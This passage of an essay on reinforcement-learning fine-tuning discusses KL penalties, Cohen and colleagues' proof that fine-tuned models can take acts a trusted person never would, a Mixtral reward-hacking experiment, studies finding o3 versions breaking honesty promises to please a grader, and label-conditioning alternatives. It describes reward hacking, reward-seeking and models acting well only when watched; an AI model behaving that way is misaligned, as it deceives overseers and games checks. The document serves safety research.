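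The formula for π* shows how accuracy can rise while calibration falls. Suppose the answer to a certain kind of question is "yes" 70% of the time, and nothing in the question shows when it is "no". A good base model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Developers then fine-tune the model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and β = 0.1. The average reward is 0.7 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no", so the odds of "yes" grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, and its probability rises to 99.2%. Sampled answers are now right 70% of the time, up from 58%, but the probability the model gives "yes" is far too high.

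Nothing went wrong in this training, and the model acquired no hidden goal. porby likewise doesn't take GPT-4's miscalibration as proof of goal-seeking, and suggests several possible causes: reinforcement learning is often unstable, the miscalibration might accurately reflect people's ratings, and a single narrow reward lets training change anything the reward doesn't track.

### Acts that an imitator can't rule out

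Developers also use the KL penalty for safety. If the base model would almost never do something terrible, a fine-tuned model that does it incurs a large penalty. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) ask whether this still works when the base model only predicts what people the developers trust would do.

Suppose the 0.1% output from the earlier example is an act the trusted person would never take. This mistake adds only 0.0014 bits to the imitator's loss, so by the usual measure it has learned the person almost perfectly. Fine-tuning can still raise the act's probability to 96%. The fine-tuned model's divergence from the imitator is then 6.4 nats, but its divergence from the person is infinite, because the person gave the act zero probability. Training an imitator keeps KL(person ‖ imitator) small, but safety depends on KL(fine-tuned model ‖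 person). Cohen and colleagues prove that the first can be tiny while the second is infinite.

A careful Bayesian must leave some probability on such acts, because no finite record proves that a person would never do something. The problem is worse in unfamiliar situations. Laplace's rule is a simple estimate that adds one imaginary case of each outcome to the record. If the person has faced a choice between two acts 10,000 times and never taken the second, the rule gives the second act a probability of 0.01%. After eight such choices it gives 10%, and in a situation that has never come up it gives 50%.

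Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an imitator that uses Solomonoff's prior. For every program that predicts the person, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the reward. If the addition takes Δ bits, the longer program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original, and no data from before the event can change that ratio. A fine-tuned model can therefore switch to this behaviour after the event while diverging from the imitator by only about Δ bits in total, however long it goes on acting. The extra bits have to describe the reward, the event and one number needed in the search for a good policy, plus a fixed amount of code. If Δ were 200 bits, a limit of 0.01 bits per token would allow the switch within 20,000 tokens.

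More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, fewer simple events remain unprecedented, so the simplest one left takes longer to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They illustrate this slow growth by comparing descriptions of the simplest new thing that happened to you last month and the simplest one from your second month of life.

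Like the programs in Christiano's argument, these programs agree with all the data until the moment that matters. But they don't have to be written by simulated beings or have much weight, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever raises the reward. The theorem shows only that a bad policy fits within the budget for an imitator that no computer can run. Whether real training finds such a policy is an empirical question.

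### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open base model. An agent wrote a teacher's lines in a 256-token conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A separate program scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it sounded, and these scores were the agent's reward. The researchers designed the agent so that its divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 nats per conversation in some runs and 20 in others.

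With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the program gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The agent also dropped the blank lines between turns, which left room for more replies. Most of the nats it used were in the first few turns, because after several silent exchanges Mixtral itself predicts more silence. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of them on the same strategy and managed it only some of the time. When GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts, it judged Mixtral's own teacher better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

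A divergence budget of 10 nats lets a model always do what its base model does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would behave as the agent did, so the agent had probably moved further from human teachers than from Mixtral. They also tried longer conversations with the same total budgets, which lowers the average divergence per token. The agent was silent about as often as before with 10 nats, and more often with 20. So a low average divergence per token doesn't show that the behaviour has stayed close to the original.

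The experiment doesn't test one step of the argument, that reward-maximising policies are simple in general. Silence is a simple policy, but not because it earns a high reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty from the cautious imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. This imitator gives each act the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses assigns. As long as the true hypothesis is among them, that probability never exceeds the person's own. Any model that stays within a given budget of the cautious imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the person, and it cannot take an act that the person would never take. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on an ensemble of ordinary networks when a mistake could be catastrophic.

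### Reward-seeking

A fine-tuned model might also learn to aim at the grader's approval. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes this reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward by doing something its designers didn't intend. A system that steers a video-game boat in endless circles to collect points is reward hacking, but it has no concept of a grader. A model that considers faking its test results, works out that the grader would notice, and then does the job properly is reward-seeking but not reward hacking. Meinke worries that such a model will behave well under supervision and badly once it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

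Reward-seeking is hard to measure because it looks like good behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, separates the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. The researchers train two copies of a model, each on about 20 million tokens of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of Python code and the users prefer another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The model is reward-seeking to the extent that the copies then write different code, each in the style its supposed grader prefers.

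The documents describe only what each party likes, never how AI models respond, so the model can't imitate a described behaviour. The parties' preferences must also conflict, because in early trials with documents about a single party, models inferred that the others shared its preferences. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party each time on short Python tasks.

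They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, leadership or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little over the run. In another test, the model had promised to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

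| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had broken its promises at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task changed little. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour, even though its developers supposedly preferred finishing the task. Both of the early version's rates fell well below its starting rate, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that so many documents about honesty made any model more honest. That effect doesn't explain why the gap between the columns grew from 16 points in the early version to 78 in the late one.

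They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. Its average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate the o3 study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was one person's course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that every reinforcement learning run will produce the effect.

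### Why varied training may favour it

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL*, an earlier forum post, suggests that variety in the training environments is one such pressure, and that more variety makes reward-seeking more likely.

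If developers divide 10,000 training updates equally among 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them can benefit from 1,000 updates. With 1,000 environments, it can benefit from only 10. A strategy that works in every environment can benefit from all 10,000 in both cases.

*Physics of RL* argues this with a toy model. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that rely on a skill specific to the task. Whichever kind gets more reward becomes more common, and practice in one environment partly carries over to others. If reasoning about the reward helps at first, and carries over at least as well as the specific skills, it becomes the dominant kind once there are enough environments. The rarer it is at the start, the more environments this takes.

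The post's author calls several of the assumptions unrealistic. One is that getting better at a task doesn't help the attempts that also reason about reward. A commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort of learning to reason about reward, which may not be worthwhile if a network needs the specific skills anyway. Other general strategies would also benefit from variety, including honest ones such as checking one's work. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of several motivations that training could select equally well, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

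This complicates porby's distinction between a character's goals and the model's. On the Bayesian reading, the base model could already write many characters, some of them eager to please a grader, and the reward was evidence for those characters. The goal would still belong to a character. But if that character appears whatever the prompt is, the distinction makes little practical difference. Porby's *FAQ* gives the reason when it discusses a model that predicts only one person.

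### Labels instead of rewards

porby would keep the predictive loss and put the feedback into the model's input. People or programs label each training text, for example as good or bad, and the model learns to predict the text that follows each label. Anyone who wants good text then starts the prompt with the good label. The best predictor for such data gives

P(text | good) = P(text) · P(good | text) / P(good).

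This is a Bayesian update like the one in π*, but no text can become more than 1/P(good) times as likely, because P(good | text) can't exceed 1. If 10% of texts have the good label, an output with a probability of 0.1% can rise to at most 1%, whereas the reward in the earlier example raised it to 96%. This limit also makes labels less powerful, because the model writes typical good text rather than the best text it could.

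Decision transformers apply the idea with a number. Their input includes the total reward still to come, and they learn to predict actions that fit it. In chess, this number works like a skill level, and porby writes that the model can play at any level it saw in training and slightly beyond. porby also writes that simple good and bad labels work "extremely well", but gives no figures.

Using several labels can keep qualities separate that a single reward would combine. If a reward adds niceness and correctness together, a nice but incorrect answer can score the same as a rude but correct one. With separate labels, a user can ask for any combination. porby's example of a very nice, very incorrect answer is a cheerful explanation that dolphins have thumbs on the inside of their flippers. If a label turned out to harm calibration, developers could add another label for calibration. A label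 can also replace a long prompt, if developers train the model to respond to one special token as it would have responded to 30,000 tokens of instructions.

But combining labels makes examples scarce. If ten independent labels each fit a quarter of all texts, only about one text in a million has all ten, and Li and Teng's theorems allow large errors in contexts that rare. If a user asks for a quality that no training text had, the data don't determine the answer. Labels also record what the labeller believed, so even a perfect predictor given the label "correct" will sometimes produce errors that would have fooled the labeller. porby considers such mistakes less dangerous than mistakes in a reward, because nothing is searching for outputs that exploit them.

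That protection depends on labelling a fixed set of texts. Labels can only select among behaviours already in the data, so developers who want new abilities may label new attempts written by the model and train the next model on the good ones. Suppose the output with 0.1% probability always gets the good label and every other output gets it 10% of the time. Each round then multiplies the first output's odds by ten, and after four rounds its probability is 91%.
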